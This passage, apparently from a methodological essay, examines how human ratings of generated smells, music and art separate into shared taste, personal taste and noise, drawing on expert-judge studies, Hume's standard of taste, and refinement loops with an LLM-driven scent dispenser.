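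which gives σ = 1.00. Memory therefore makes people look slightly more consistent than they are. They describe the error as about 10%, which is correct for the standard deviation, but the variance rises by about 20%. In the worked example, noise would go from 0.2 to 0.24 and personal taste from 0.4 to 0.36, which changes little. Memory is a serious problem when people rate one picture over and over, and a minor one with nine pictures or more.

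How noisy people's ratings are also depends on the number of pictures. The variance of repeated beauty ratings grew with the 0.15 power of that number, so ten times as many pictures would raise the variance by about 40%. Judgements that have a correct answer were noisy too. When people rated how squashed an ellipse was, the standard deviation for a fresh look was 1.07, which made them about as inconsistent as they were when rating the beauty of a photograph.

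In the most comparable study in music, *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) recorded 22 highly trained women singing the same melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria. Among the 62 listeners, the beholder index was 0.61 for both lullabies and opera, and 0.74 for pop. The researchers had expected listeners to agree most about lullabies, which exist in every culture, and least about opera.

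The listeners were also much less consistent than the women in Vienna. Their first and second ratings correlated at only 0.49, so about half the variance was noise. Multiplying 0.49 by one minus the beholder index gives a rough estimate of the shared part, 0.19 for lullabies. The table compares the results, excluding rater effects.

| What people judged | Shared taste | Personal taste | Noise | Beholder index |
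|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's faces | 50% | 29% | 21% | 0.36 |
| Lullaby or opera singing | 19% | 30% | 51% | 0.61 |
| Pop singing | 13% | 36% | 51% | 0.74 |
| Abstract art | 19% | 55% | 27% | 0.74 |

Pop singing and abstract art have the same beholder index, but people were much surer of their taste in art. The shared part for singing is low partly because the 22 singers were all skilled and sang the same melodies, so their performances didn't differ much in quality.

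Average ratings of music can be stable even when individual listeners agree little. Bruder and colleagues mention that in their earlier work on pop singing, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.16, yet the average ratings of German and American listeners were highly correlated.

People agree less about landscapes and architecture than about faces, but more than about artworks. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* lists the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's as 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, about 0.4 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. The usual explanation is that faces and landscapes matter to everybody in similar ways, while people bring their own associations to things other people have made. If that is right, evaluators of generated music and art should expect a large part of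 each judgement to be personal.

### Agreement depends on the question

People can also agree more about one aspect of an item than another. In *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 83 people, most of them experienced musicians, compared a reference excerpt with two others. They chose which excerpt matched the reference in melody, harmony, rhythm, voice and timbre, or answered "neither". Across 300 such sets, agreement was highest for melody, at 81.6%, and lowest for harmony, at 75.0%. Melody is usually in the foreground, while listeners must follow chords within the mix to hear the harmony.

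These percentages make agreement look stronger than it was. They seem to be the share of raters who chose the winning answer, with ties left out, and most sets had only three or four raters. If three people each picked one of three answers at random, there would be a winning answer 78% of the time, and on average 71% of the raters would have chosen it. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and for melody it was around 0.60, which is respectable.

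The items affected agreement even more than the question did. For 120 sets that Batlle-Roca and colleagues made with the generator Stable Audio Open, agreement (kappa) was at most 0.19 for every attribute, and participants mostly answered "neither". The method introduced audible flaws and often failed to produce clips that resembled the reference, so participants had little resemblance to agree on. They agreed about as much on generated clips from press reports about possible plagiarism as on human music.

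These figures compare different people, so they don't show whether musicians hear harmony differently from one another or whether each of them is unsure. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* includes repeated ratings, which can separate the two. When people rated how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked, their ratings correlated at 0.87 with their own repeat ratings and 0.79 with other people's. For how dominant the faces looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. The beholder index is therefore about 0.09 for masculinity or femininity and 0.40 for dominance. People were less sure of their own answers about dominance, and their ideas of what it looks like were also more personal.

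### The panel average as a substitute for ground truth

When there is no correct answer, researchers often treat the average of a panel as if it were one. In *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception* (2023), Lee, Mayhew and colleagues trained a neural network to predict what a molecule smells like from its chemical structure. To test it, they had a trained panel of at least 15 people smell 400 new molecules and rate how well each of 55 words, such as "garlic" or "musk", described them. After they excluded faint and contaminated samples, 323 molecules remained.

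For each molecule, one study ranked the panellists by how closely their ratings matched the panel average. The model came closer to the average than the median panellist for 53% of the molecules, and an older type of model did so for 41%.

The network is therefore about as good as a typical panellist at predicting the panel's average. Monell Center's *A Step Closer to Digitizing the Sense of Smell*, a news item from the institute that ran the panel, claims that the network did better "than any single panelist". The 53% doesn't support that claim, because about half the panellists do better than the median on any given molecule.

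A model can come closer to the average rating than a panellist does without describing smells more correctly. If a panellist smells something that most people don't, her ratings move away from the average even when they describe her own experience perfectly, while the model has no personal perception to affect its ratings in this way.

In the worked example, one rater's scores correlate at about 0.61 with the average of 20 others. A model that predicted shared taste perfectly would correlate with that average at √0.93 ≈ 0.96, so it would beat nearly every human. But the same model would correlate with one rater's next scores at only √0.4 ≈ 0.63, while that rater's own previous scores would correlate with them at 0.8.

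Models have the same advantage when they are scored against individual votes. Suppose 80% of listeners prefer clip A to clip B. A model that always answers A will match a random listener's vote 80% of the time, but a second random listener will match that vote only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. This may partly explain why the music reward model built by Ma and colleagues matched the original votes slightly more often than human annotators did.

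A panel's average can also describe a sample accurately but be wrong about the molecule being studied, because the sample may be contaminated. Lee and colleagues checked 50 of their samples chemically and found that contaminants caused the smell in 15 of them. The panel described one molecule as buttery because its sample contained traces of diacetyl, which smells of butter. That description was correct for the sample, but the model was predicting the smell of the molecule without the contaminant.

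As in *TasteBench*, noise in the average ratings limits how well any model can match them. In *A semantic-based community model for high-fidelity tuning of olfactory mixture distances* by Satarifard, Sisson and colleagues (2026), teams competed to predict how different two mixtures of molecules smell. On 50 new pairs of mixtures, the panel's average ratings in two sessions correlated at 0.74, which Satarifard and colleagues treat as the upper limit for models. The best combined model reached 0.54.

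I think the ceiling is higher than 0.74, so the models have more room to improve than the comparison suggests. That figure is the correlation between two noisy sets of averages, whereas a perfect model's predictions would have no noise. If both sessions were equally noisy, such a model would correlate with either one at √0.74 ≈ 0.86.

A repeat with the same panel is also weak evidence that different people would agree. In the worked example, the same 20 raters would reproduce their average at 0.98, because they have the same personal tastes each time, while 20 new raters would match it at 0.93. The gap is much wider with small panels, at 0.89 and 0.67 for three raters.

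### One output for everyone or one for each person

The split between shared and personal taste determines how much a developer could gain by personalising outputs. Suppose a generator produces ten candidate recipes whose qualities follow bell curves. On average, the best of the ten is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The variances from the worked example give these gains in liking, measured in standard deviations of the ratings:

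| How the developer chooses | Calculation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| The most popular recipe, for everyone | √0.4 × 1.54 | 0.97 |
| The recipe each person rated highest, once | 0.8 × 1.54 | 1.23 |
| Each person's true favourite | √0.8 × 1.54 | 1.38 |

The gain from perfect personalisation is 1 / √(1 − beholder index) times the gain from the best single choice. An index of 0.5 makes it about 41% larger. With the indices above, the ratio would be 1.25 for faces, 1.6 for lullabies and nearly 2 for pop singing and abstract art.

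In practice nobody knows a person's true favourite, and a rating contains noise. One earlier rating from the person is a better guide to what they like than a perfect average of everyone else's whenever

(correlation with oneself)² > correlation between raters.

In the worked example, 0.64 is greater than 0.4, so the person's own rating is better. The condition holds for every row of the table of faces, voices and art, though only narrowly for lullabies, at 0.24 against 0.19. It fails if shared taste is 0.4, personal taste is 0.1 and noise is 0.5. In that case, a developer who personalised outputs from single ratings would mostly be responding to noise, and people would be happier with the popular choice.

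Personalisation also takes effort from the user, who has to judge samples before the developer can learn their tastes. With smells, a dozen trials is close to the practical limit for one session. If personal tastes followed a few patterns, a handful of ratings could be enough to show which pattern a person fits.

In *Modeling individual differences in chord pleasantness judgments*, Frank and Harrison (2026) had 106 people rate 68 chords and separated the listeners' preferences from noise. Those preferences differed mainly in how much people minded the roughness of clashing notes and how they felt about the number of notes in a chord. A music service could estimate both from a short test.

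People also differ in how close their taste is to the average. *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience (2022)* reports a moderate correlation between how typical a person's taste is in images and how typical it is in everyday sounds. Choosing the single most popular output is therefore less fair than it seems, because some of the people who dislike the popular picture will also dislike the popular sound.

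## Experts and non-experts as judges

Averaging over raters gives everyone's opinion the same weight. A developer could instead ask a few perfumers, chefs or conservatory teachers, assuming that their opinions are worth more. That could be because experts notice differences that other people miss, share a vocabulary for describing them, or give more consistent answers when they judge something twice. They may also have some authority over what is good, so that people who disagree with them are mistaken.

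A sommelier who can always tell two vintages apart may still be poor at predicting which one most people would enjoy, so each ability needs its own evidence.

Studies also differ in whom they call an expert. *MuSpike* (Liang, Tang and Zeng, 2025) defined experts as people with formal academic training in music. *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* (2026) counted listeners as experts if they had more than three years of musical background, worked in music, or rated their own appreciation of music above 3. By that definition, 25 of the 35 listeners were experts.

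### Noticing finer differences

Ordinary drinkers often fail to tell wines apart, so experts have plenty of room to do better. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) describes two triangle tests by Weil, one comparing a good vintage with a bad one and the other a reserve bottling with a regular one. In each test, the wines differed in price by a factor of roughly ten. Tasters were right 41% and 40% of the time, while guessing would give 33%. After correction for guessing, only about one taster in ten noticed a difference.

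Goldstein and colleagues add that the tasters who could distinguish the vintages were about as likely to prefer the bad one as the good one. However, about 30 of every 41 correct answers would have been lucky guesses, so this result mostly describes people who couldn't tell the wines apart.

Liang and colleagues played short music excerpts to 76 people and asked whether a person or a machine had composed each one. Those with no training were right 59% of the time, amateur musicians 83% and formally trained musicians 79%. Part of the formally trained musicians' high score may come from a readiness to answer "AI", since 750 of the 810 pieces came from AI models and a listener who always gave that answer would have scored about 93%. They recognised only 28% of the human pieces.

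Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, asked 71 musically trained listeners whether each melody was written by a composer, generated by a program trained on that composer's songs, or generated by the program and then revised by the composer. Listeners correctly identified 45% of the human melodies, compared with 33% expected from guessing, and did little better than chance on the other two kinds. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped.

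Everyday experience may not help much either. In the scent dispenser study, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how familiar people said they were with a target and whether they picked out its generated version. But participants rated their familiarity after smelling the real item and learning its name, so some may have meant only that they knew what durian was.

### Describing what they notice

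Trained food panels learn a shared vocabulary. Experience alone may not produce one, and an expert's words may not mean much to anyone else. In another of Weil's tests, about half the tasters picked the odd glass out. About half of those then matched a critic's description to the right wine, which is no better than guessing. Even though some of them had only guessed the odd glass, around 75% should have matched the description correctly if the others had found it useful.

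Musical training seems to matter little when listeners match music to descriptions in ordinary words. In *TASTE*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built two piano generators that accept descriptions of a scene or mood, such as waiting for someone who never arrives. Their 22 listeners chose which of two descriptions matched each clip. For the new generators' clips, listeners with less than two years of musical training were right 78.3% of the time, and the others 77.8%. With so few listeners, a true difference of 10 percentage points in either direction is possible.

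Researchers can ask experts more specific questions because experts know the technical vocabulary. Liang and colleagues asked only the formally trained listeners about harmonic progression, and these listeners rated the harmony of the team's best generator 1.13 points lower than that of human music on a 5-point scale. The difference on an automatic measure of consonance was only 0.02. A developer can see from the experts' ratings that the way chords follow one another needs work, which would not be clear from a low liking score.

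Experts who use the same terms can still give different scores. In *Singing Timbre Popularity Assessment Based on Multimodal Large Foundation Model* (2025), two experts scored 30 singing performances. Their scores were identical about 44% of the time for breath control and 28% of the time for emotional expression, although most were within a point of each other.

Untrained raters may agree even less when the question is strange. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), people rated how salty, sweet, bitter and sour generated music sounded. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.10 and 0.19 in Japan, Argentina and Italy. A further study could test whether musicians or chefs would agree more.

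### Giving the same answer twice

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested how consistent expert judges were, without their knowing. From 2005 to 2008, each panel of four judges received 30 wines, three of which were poured from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year.

Only about 10% of the wine judges consistently scored the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

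Hodgson's results show that expertise doesn't guarantee consistency, but they don't show that experts are less consistent than other people, because no ordinary drinkers judged the same wines. A competition is also a difficult test of consistency, because if most of the wines are competently made, small changes in a judge's impression can move a wine from one medal to another.

Competitions can compensate for inconsistent judges by repeating the tasting and averaging the scores. If two scores by the same judge correlate at 0.5, the average of three tastings has a reliability of 3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75. Competitions could also invite back only the judges who scored consistently, but that works only if the same judges are consistent again the next year, since a few in a group of nearly 70 will look consistent by luck.

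### Whether experts decide what is good

David Hume gave the classic argument for the authority of experts in his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). It starts from the observation that people say there is no disputing about taste but don't believe it in every case. Hume wrote that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would seem as wrong as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife.

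Hume argued that some works have qualities that naturally please people, but that many people are in no condition to respond to them, just as someone with a fever can't judge flavours. He therefore took the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of judges who are free of such defects. These judges have strong sense, a delicate perception of detail, practice, experience of comparing many works, and no prejudice.

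Hume illustrated delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. The key confirms that the men tasted leather and iron, but it doesn't show that wine is better without them.

One objection to Hume's argument is that it is circular, because it defines good works as those that good judges approve of and good judges as those who approve of good works. The philosopher Peter Kivy replied that most of Hume's five qualities can be established without knowing which works are good. For example, a key hidden in a cask of wine can test a judge's delicacy, and anyone can count how many wines the judge has tasted. Strong sense and prejudice are harder to identify without relying on some view of what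 is good.

The other main objection is that even if such judges exist, other people have no obvious reason to share their preferences. A reader who enjoys Ogilby seems to lose nothing by continuing to read him. Jerrold Levinson called this the real problem with Hume's essay. He answered that some works have rewarded people for centuries and in many cultures. Judges who appreciate those works can probably recognise others that would be equally rewarding, so their advice is useful to anyone who wants such experiences.

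On this view, the experts' authority rests on a prediction that other people would get more out of the recommended work if they learned to appreciate it. Testing that prediction would mean following people while they learned. For a song generated last week, there is no long record to rely on.

Hume also assumed that ordinary people already treat some aesthetic judgements as correct. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, asked 2,392 people in 19 countries to describe something beautiful and then imagine someone who didn't find it beautiful at all. Most did not say that only one of the two was correct. This counts against the idea that people demand agreement about beauty in general, but it doesn't test Hume's example of two works far apart in quality. Hume accepted that people fall back on "each to their own" when works are nearly equal, as the outputs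 of two good generators usually are.

### Experts and ordinary drinkers on expensive wine

Blind tastings offer some evidence on whether experts and other people like the same things. Goldstein and colleagues collected 6,175 ratings from 506 people, who tasted 523 wines costing from $1.65 to $150. Neither the tasters nor the servers knew the prices. Each taster rated the wines from 1 ("bad") to 4 ("great"), and about 12% of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course. The fitted ratings were

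untrained: 2.337 − 0.048 × ln(price)

trained: 1.889 + 0.090 × ln(price).

When the price is ten times higher, the predicted rating is 0.11 lower for untrained drinkers and 0.21 higher for trained ones, or about 4 points lower and 7 points higher on a 100-point scale. Trained tasters gave lower ratings than untrained drinkers to wines below about $26 and higher ratings to wines above that price.

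The evidence that trained and untrained tasters respond differently to expensive wine is fairly strong (p = 0.015), but the evidence that trained tasters prefer it is weak (p = 0.095). Price and training together explain only 0.5% of the variation in ratings, so knowing both barely helps predict whether a particular person will enjoy a particular bottle.

Price is also a questionable measure of quality. Goldstein and colleagues mention research showing that the critic Robert Parker's ratings raised the price of Bordeaux, so when trained tasters prefer expensive wine, they may partly be agreeing with other experts. The data don't show whether training changed people's taste or people with a certain taste chose to train. On Levinson's view this matters, because a drinker has a reason to train only if training would teach them to enjoy something new.

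### Agreement between experts as a measure of creativity

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed a way to use expert judgements without first deciding what makes something good. In her consensual assessment technique, a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. Participants all do the same open-ended task, such as making a collage from identical materials. Judges who know the field then rate the results separately and in different random orders, using their own idea of creativity. They compare the works with one another rather than with the field's masterpieces. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that researchers can check whether the judges distinguish creativity from them.

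If the judges agree well enough, their average rating becomes the score. Researchers often ask for a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.7, but ten judges can reach that even if their ratings correlate at only 0.19 on average. Judges can also agree because they all learned the same fashion at the same schools. The definition also depends on who counts as an "appropriate" observer, which brings back some of the circularity in Hume's argument.

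Experts are expensive, so researchers have tried replacing them with non-experts. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008), James Kaufman, John Baer and colleagues had 10 experts and 106 students rate 205 short poems. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only about 0.2. Noise is unlikely to explain this with so many students, and the students as a group seem to have valued different things than the experts did. In a later study of short stories, the correlation was about 0.7, perhaps because most people read more stories than poems.

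Novices can replace experts for only some kinds of work. A developer who wants to save money could first have both groups rate the same small sample. If the two groups' average ratings match closely, novices can probably rate the rest.

### Three experts and twelve cartridges

Experts can also provide a standard by making the items themselves. To see how well people could use the scent dispenser, Chen and colleagues recruited three experts: an executive pastry chef, a perfumer who creates custom scents, and a taste researcher who had worked as a barista. Working separately, the experts smelled the real item for each of the 50 targets and proposed a recipe. They then smelled the result, rated its similarity from 1 to 7, and adjusted the recipe until they saw no point in continuing. The researchers encouraged them to finish within three rounds. Each expert took 3.3 hours on average, or about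 four minutes per smell.

The experts' ratings of their own recipes averaged 4.22 for the barista, 5.40 for the pastry chef and 3.86 for the perfumer. Choosing the highest raw score for each target would have favoured the chef, so Chen and colleagues first standardised the scores:

z = (rating − that expert's mean) / that expert's standard deviation.

A 6 from the chef becomes (6 − 5.40) / 0.90 = 0.67, while a 5 from the perfumer becomes (5 − 3.86) / 0.93 = 1.23, so the perfumer's recipe would win.

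Standardising the ratings assumes that the experts' averages differ only because some experts are more generous. But the experts rated only their own recipes, so the chef may have composed better smells, and standardising would erase that advantage. The final set contained 17 recipes from the barista, 16 from the chef and 17 from the perfumer, which Chen and colleagues present as a sign that no expert dominated. However, standardising gives all three experts the same average, so a nearly even split was likely whoever was best. To separate skill from generosity, each expert would have to rate all three recipes for a target without knowing who made them.

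The experts also rated their recipes higher than other people did. Their self-ratings averaged about 4.5 across all 150 recipes and were presumably higher for the 50 chosen ones, which participants in the main study rated 3.79 on average. Experts adjust recipes to suit their own noses, and picking the highest of three self-ratings favours whoever happened to be optimistic. Experts may be strict about smells they know well, too. The barista's lowest score, 1 out of 7, was for coffee beans, even though one of the cartridges contains coffee.

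The expert recipes, which the language model roughly matched on recognition, are therefore a reasonable baseline for what practised people can do with this device in a few minutes per smell. Chen and colleagues rightly say that the recipes are not perceptual ground truth. They also don't show the best that the 12 cartridges or professional perfumers could achieve, since only one of the three experts was a perfumer.

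### Trained and untrained listeners on generated music

Little direct evidence exists on how musical training changes people's ratings of generated music. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 listening studies and found that few had systematically tested the effect of expertise. Some studies use only experts. *MusicEval* (2025), for example, collected 13,740 ratings from 14 conservatory teachers and students, so its ratings can't show whether other listeners would agree.

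Yao and colleagues compared experts and non-experts. The table gives the average quality ratings out of 5. The reference pieces were themselves AI-generated, but people had selected and labelled them for the training data.

| Source of clip | Under two years of training | Two years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Reference pieces | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| New generator, first version | 3.37 | 3.17 |
| New generator, second version | 2.97 | 2.53 |
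| MIDI-LLM | 2.93 | 2.72 |
| text2midi | 2.90 | 2.56 |

The more trained listeners rated every source lower, but both groups put the same two sources at the top. The second version of the new generator dropped from third to last, but this may be chance because each average comes from only 30 or 36 ratings. A developer could use either group here to find the best system, but comparing a 3.4 from one group with a 3.2 from the other would be misleading.

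Liang and colleagues found a different pattern. Music from their best generator averaged 2.24 out of 5 for pleasantness among untrained listeners, 1.56 among amateur musicians and 2.31 among formally trained ones. They suggest that experts are more open to unfamiliar music. That is possible, but the expert group had only 13 people and the generators were weak, so the result may not apply to current systems.

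People with a moderate amount of training were also the harshest group in *MusiChat* (2026), where 35 listeners rated how natural generated melodies sounded. Each of the three experience groups gave its highest average to a different version of the system. This is weak evidence that training changes taste, because all three favourites would differ 22% of the time if each group's favourite were random.

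*MusicLayout* (2026) draws a conclusion from an even smaller difference. Experienced listeners rated its output 3.183 out of 5 for fit to the prompt, against 3.108 for an existing system, and the paper suggests that these listeners may pay more attention to structure. Each average comes from 36 ratings. If ratings typically vary by about one point, a difference of 0.075 could easily be due to chance.

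Reporting averages for overlapping groups can also hide a difference between experts and non-experts. *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* gives one average for all 35 listeners and another for the 25 experts, so both averages include the experts. If everyone rated the same clips, the gap between the experts and the 10 non-experts would be 3.5 times the gap between the two published averages.

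Experts and lay readers disagree more clearly about generated writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 159 expert and lay readers blindly compare short passages in which trained writers and AI models imitated well-known authors. When the models worked only from prompts, experts strongly preferred the human passages, while lay readers' preferences were mixed. After the models were further trained on an author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages. Findings about what experts dislike in generated work can therefore become outdated when the generator changes.

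### Choosing raters to suit the question

The raters should be the people whose responses the claim is about. Expertise should be required only when answering the question takes a skill those people lack.

| Question | Suitable raters | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Will customers enjoy it? | People from the intended audience | Whether the sample resembles that audience |
| Does it fulfil a private request, such as "Sister's hug"? | The person who made the request | Whether they would say the same later |
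| Can people recognise what it is meant to be? | Ordinary users | Accuracy compared with guessing |
| Is there a subtle difference between two versions? | People who have passed a discrimination test | Performance on hidden repeats |
| What exactly is wrong with it? | A trained panel or experienced practitioners | Whether they use the terms in the same way |
| Is it good by the standards of a profession or tradition? | Several practitioners, working independently | How much they agree, and whether they trained together |

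A chef can explain why a restaurant burger's patty is dry, but diners should decide whether the burger goes on the menu. A song generator for both film composers and casual users needs raters from both groups and separate results for each, because a pooled average would mostly reflect whichever group was easier to recruit.

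## Refinement loops as a source of evidence

Only the person who asked for the smell of "my grandma's house" can say whether a generated version is right. They can score it, then ask for a change, smell the new version and judge again. A refinement round is one cycle in which the user judges an output and asks for a change, the system revises it, and the user judges the result.

In the scent dispenser that Chen and colleagues built, the language model receives the original request, the current recipe, the earlier rounds and the latest comment. It is instructed to change only what the user criticised. When a participant wanted a generated cucumber scent to be "a little bit more grassy and less floral", the model had to adjust the existing mixture instead of starting again.

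### What ratings, rounds and requests could mean

The most obvious evidence from a loop is the rating gain, the last score minus the first. A large gain may mean that the revision improved the smell, but it may also mean that the user rated the first version too harshly or wanted to encourage the researchers.

The number of rounds is more ambiguous. A user who goes through many rounds may be struggling with the system or enjoying it. One who stops early may be satisfied or tired, or may not expect the system to do any better. In the dispenser's main study, nearly everyone who asked for a change stopped after one round, when the revised AI recipes averaged only 4.32 out of 7 for similarity, so most of these people can't have stopped because the match was excellent. They had 12 targets to get through, and every extra round meant more sniffing.

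Acceptance rates can even rank recipes in the wrong order. Participants left 52% of the expert recipes unchanged, compared with 32% of the recipes from the model with examples. A company that counted acceptances would conclude that the experts' recipes were better. But the accepted expert recipes had an average rating of 4.08, barely above the middle of the scale, while the accepted AI recipes averaged 5.35. The people who smelled the expert recipes seem to have accepted scents they liked less. They were a different group, tested later, so they may have been less fussy, or the experimenters may have encouraged comments less.

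The content of requests is the richest evidence because it can show what is wrong. Participants used the word "more" 278 times and "less" 60 times. This may be because the generated smells lacked something, or because people find it easier to name a missing quality than an unwanted one. The count also includes phrases such as "more like buttermilk", which reveal little about strength.

The device also limited how the model could respond to some requests for "more". One participant wanted the generated basil to be more intense, but a recipe contains only proportions that add up to 100%, so the model can't make the whole smell stronger. It can give a larger share to a stronger oil or add an ingredient. Adding an ingredient also makes the smell last about five seconds longer, so if the next rating goes up, the extra time may have helped.

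### Three sets of results from one device

In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues tested food smells with 26 people. On a 10-point scale, the median similarity to the real food was 5.5 when participants mixed the smell by hand, 6.0 for the model's first attempt and 8.0 after refinement. They concluded that refinement made the smells seem about as natural as real food.

Participants all went through the conditions in the same order, so the refined smells also benefited from anything that raises ratings over a session, such as growing used to the device. Randomizing the order could have removed this effect from the comparison between mixing by hand and the model's first attempt, but not from the comparison between the first attempt and the refined smell, because refinement has to come after the first attempt.

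In the revised paper's larger study, 40 of the 60 participants could ask for changes. The other 20, who smelled recipes from the model without examples, skipped this stage.

| | Model with examples | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a request for change | 163 of 240 | 115 of 240 |
| Similarity before | 3.50 | 3.48 |
| Similarity after | 4.32 | 4.02 |
| Gain | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Both gains are statistically significant. The AI recipes seem to have improved more, but Chen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.058 for the difference and rightly draw no conclusion from it. They seem to have calculated that p-value from the average gains over all 240 trials in each group (0.56 and 0.26), counting the gain as zero when nobody asked for a change. It therefore depends on both how much revisions helped and how often people asked for them. If we use only the trials with a request, the published statistics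 imply a p-value of about 0.17.

The third set of results comes from open-ended sessions in which five people who already knew the device, including a pastry chef, a sommelier and a perfume hobbyist, made 50 requests of their own. They rated how well each smell matched their expectation, and the first attempts averaged 3.42 out of 7. "Freshly washed laundry" got a 7 and "the beach" got a 1. Participants refined 32 of the 50 smells, and the average rating of those rose from 2.94 to 4.09. Ratings improved for 24 of the refined smells and ended level for the other eight.

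Surprisingly, none of the 32 ended lower. If repeat ratings of an unchanged smell correlate at 0.6, individual scores are noisy enough that we would expect three or four to drop, even with a real average improvement of this size. Participants may have remembered their first score and felt that a revision should score higher.

Users could also choose when to stop, which favours high final scores. Suppose the smell never changes and every rating is pure noise. A user who stops as soon as a rating beats the first one has a 50% chance of getting a higher rating in the next round, and a 75% chance within three rounds. The final rating will then usually be higher than the first, even though the smell is the same.

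Refinement didn't always work. One participant's seafood pasta smell still wasn't fishy enough after repeated attempts. The cartridges may not be able to produce that smell, in which case more rounds wouldn't help, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their main study whether ingredients were missing or the proportions were badly chosen.

### How much would ratings rise anyway?

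People mostly asked for changes to smells they had rated low. Some of those smells were poor matches, while others got a low rating partly through bad luck, such as a weak sniff or a distracted moment. The same bad luck usually wouldn't happen twice, so this group's second ratings would tend to be higher even if the smells stayed the same. This effect is called regression to the mean.

The size of the effect depends on how strongly repeat ratings of an unchanged smell correlate. If the correlation is r, then

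expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average).

The AI recipes had an average first rating of 4.09, and the ones people wanted to change averaged 3.50. With a correlation of 0.6, this gives

4.09 + 0.6 × (3.50 − 4.09) ≈ 3.74.

Regression to the mean alone would therefore raise the AI recipes' ratings by 0.24, which is 29% of their observed gain of 0.82. For the expert recipes, it would account for 0.12 of the 0.54 gain. Subtracting these amounts shrinks the gap between the two gains from 0.28 to 0.17, so part of the AI recipes' apparent advantage may come from their revised smells starting further below their group's average.

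The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, because nobody in this study rated an unchanged smell twice. In the odour studies described earlier, repeat ratings correlated at 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.63 for intensity. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce the regression effect to 0.12 points, and a correlation of 0.4 would increase it to 0.35. Even if repeat ratings were completely unrelated, the expected second rating would be the average, 4.09, a rise of 0.59. So regression can't explain the whole gain, provided that the first rating determined whether people asked for a change.

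Regression to the mean also affects the overall average, which rose from 4.09 to 4.65. The 77 smells that people accepted kept their first ratings, which averaged 5.35. Some of those ratings were high by luck, and with a correlation of 0.6 between first and second ratings, their average would have fallen to about 4.85 on a second rating. Since only the low-rated smells were revised and rated again, the overall average would have risen by about 0.16 even if every revision had been useless.

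### Replaying the same smell

Regression leaves 0.58 points of the AI recipes' gain unexplained, and a better recipe is only one possible cause. Participants put some effort into describing what was wrong, and people often value something more when they helped to make it. Participants also smell the revised version second, after more exposure to the ingredients.

Wanting to please the experimenter could affect the similarity ratings a good deal. Participants told an experimenter what to change rather than operating the software themselves, then waited for the new smell and said how similar it was. Some people would find it awkward to say that the change they had just asked for made no difference.

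A sham revision would control for effort, order, politeness and regression to the mean. After the participant asks for a change, the dispenser sometimes releases the same recipe again, with the same wait and the same question as in a real revision. The four effects should influence sham and real ratings equally, so the difference between the two gains measures what the new recipe contributes. For example, if sham revisions gained 0.5 points, only 0.32 of the 0.82-point gain would be due to the new recipe.

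Neither study of the dispenser included such a control. Adding one would be easy, although it would need more participants. Judging by the published statistics, the gains had a standard deviation of about 1.65 points. If the researchers had randomly answered half of the 163 requests with a sham, the margin of error for the difference would have been about half a point, and a true benefit of 0.58 would have reached significance only about 60% of the time. With 163 requests of each kind, that figure would have been almost 90%.

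Participants would have to agree to a possible replay without knowing when it would happen, as patients in drug trials agree to a possible placebo. A replay still couldn't show whether the user's comment helped, because the model's second attempt might have been better than its first even without the comment. To test that, researchers could give the model another participant's comment or ask it to try again with no comment.

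A simpler check is to present the first and last versions again at the end, in random order and without labels. Users who still prefer the last version cannot be responding to its place in the sequence.

### When people can't describe the smell

Verbal refinement also depends on users finding the right words. Chen and colleagues noticed that "maybe" and "don't know" appeared frequently in the comments. One participant said of the basil, "I don't know how to say, like it's missing some earthy tones".

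In *Sniff AI*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested how much a computer could learn from such descriptions. They had 40 people smell essential oils and describe them without naming them, while a system guessed which of 20 oils each person was smelling. A language model turned each description into a list of 3,072 numbers, and the system picked the oil whose catalogue entry had the most similar list. In the first task, the system could guess up to three times, and the participant could improve the description after each wrong guess. The system identified 22 of 80 smells (27.5%).

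In the second task, participants described how the target differed from another smell, such as "less spicy, more flowery". The device then released the system's guess, and if it was wrong, the participant compared the target with that smell instead. The system found the target in 60 of 160 cases (37.5%). But it had five guesses, and five random guesses among 20 oils would succeed up to 25% of the time, compared with 15% for the three guesses allowed with plain descriptions. After correction for guessing, comparisons scored about 0.17, hardly better than the score of about 0.15 for plain descriptions.

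The guess-by-guess results of the second task show how little the extra rounds helped.

| Guess | Targets not yet identified | Correct guesses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
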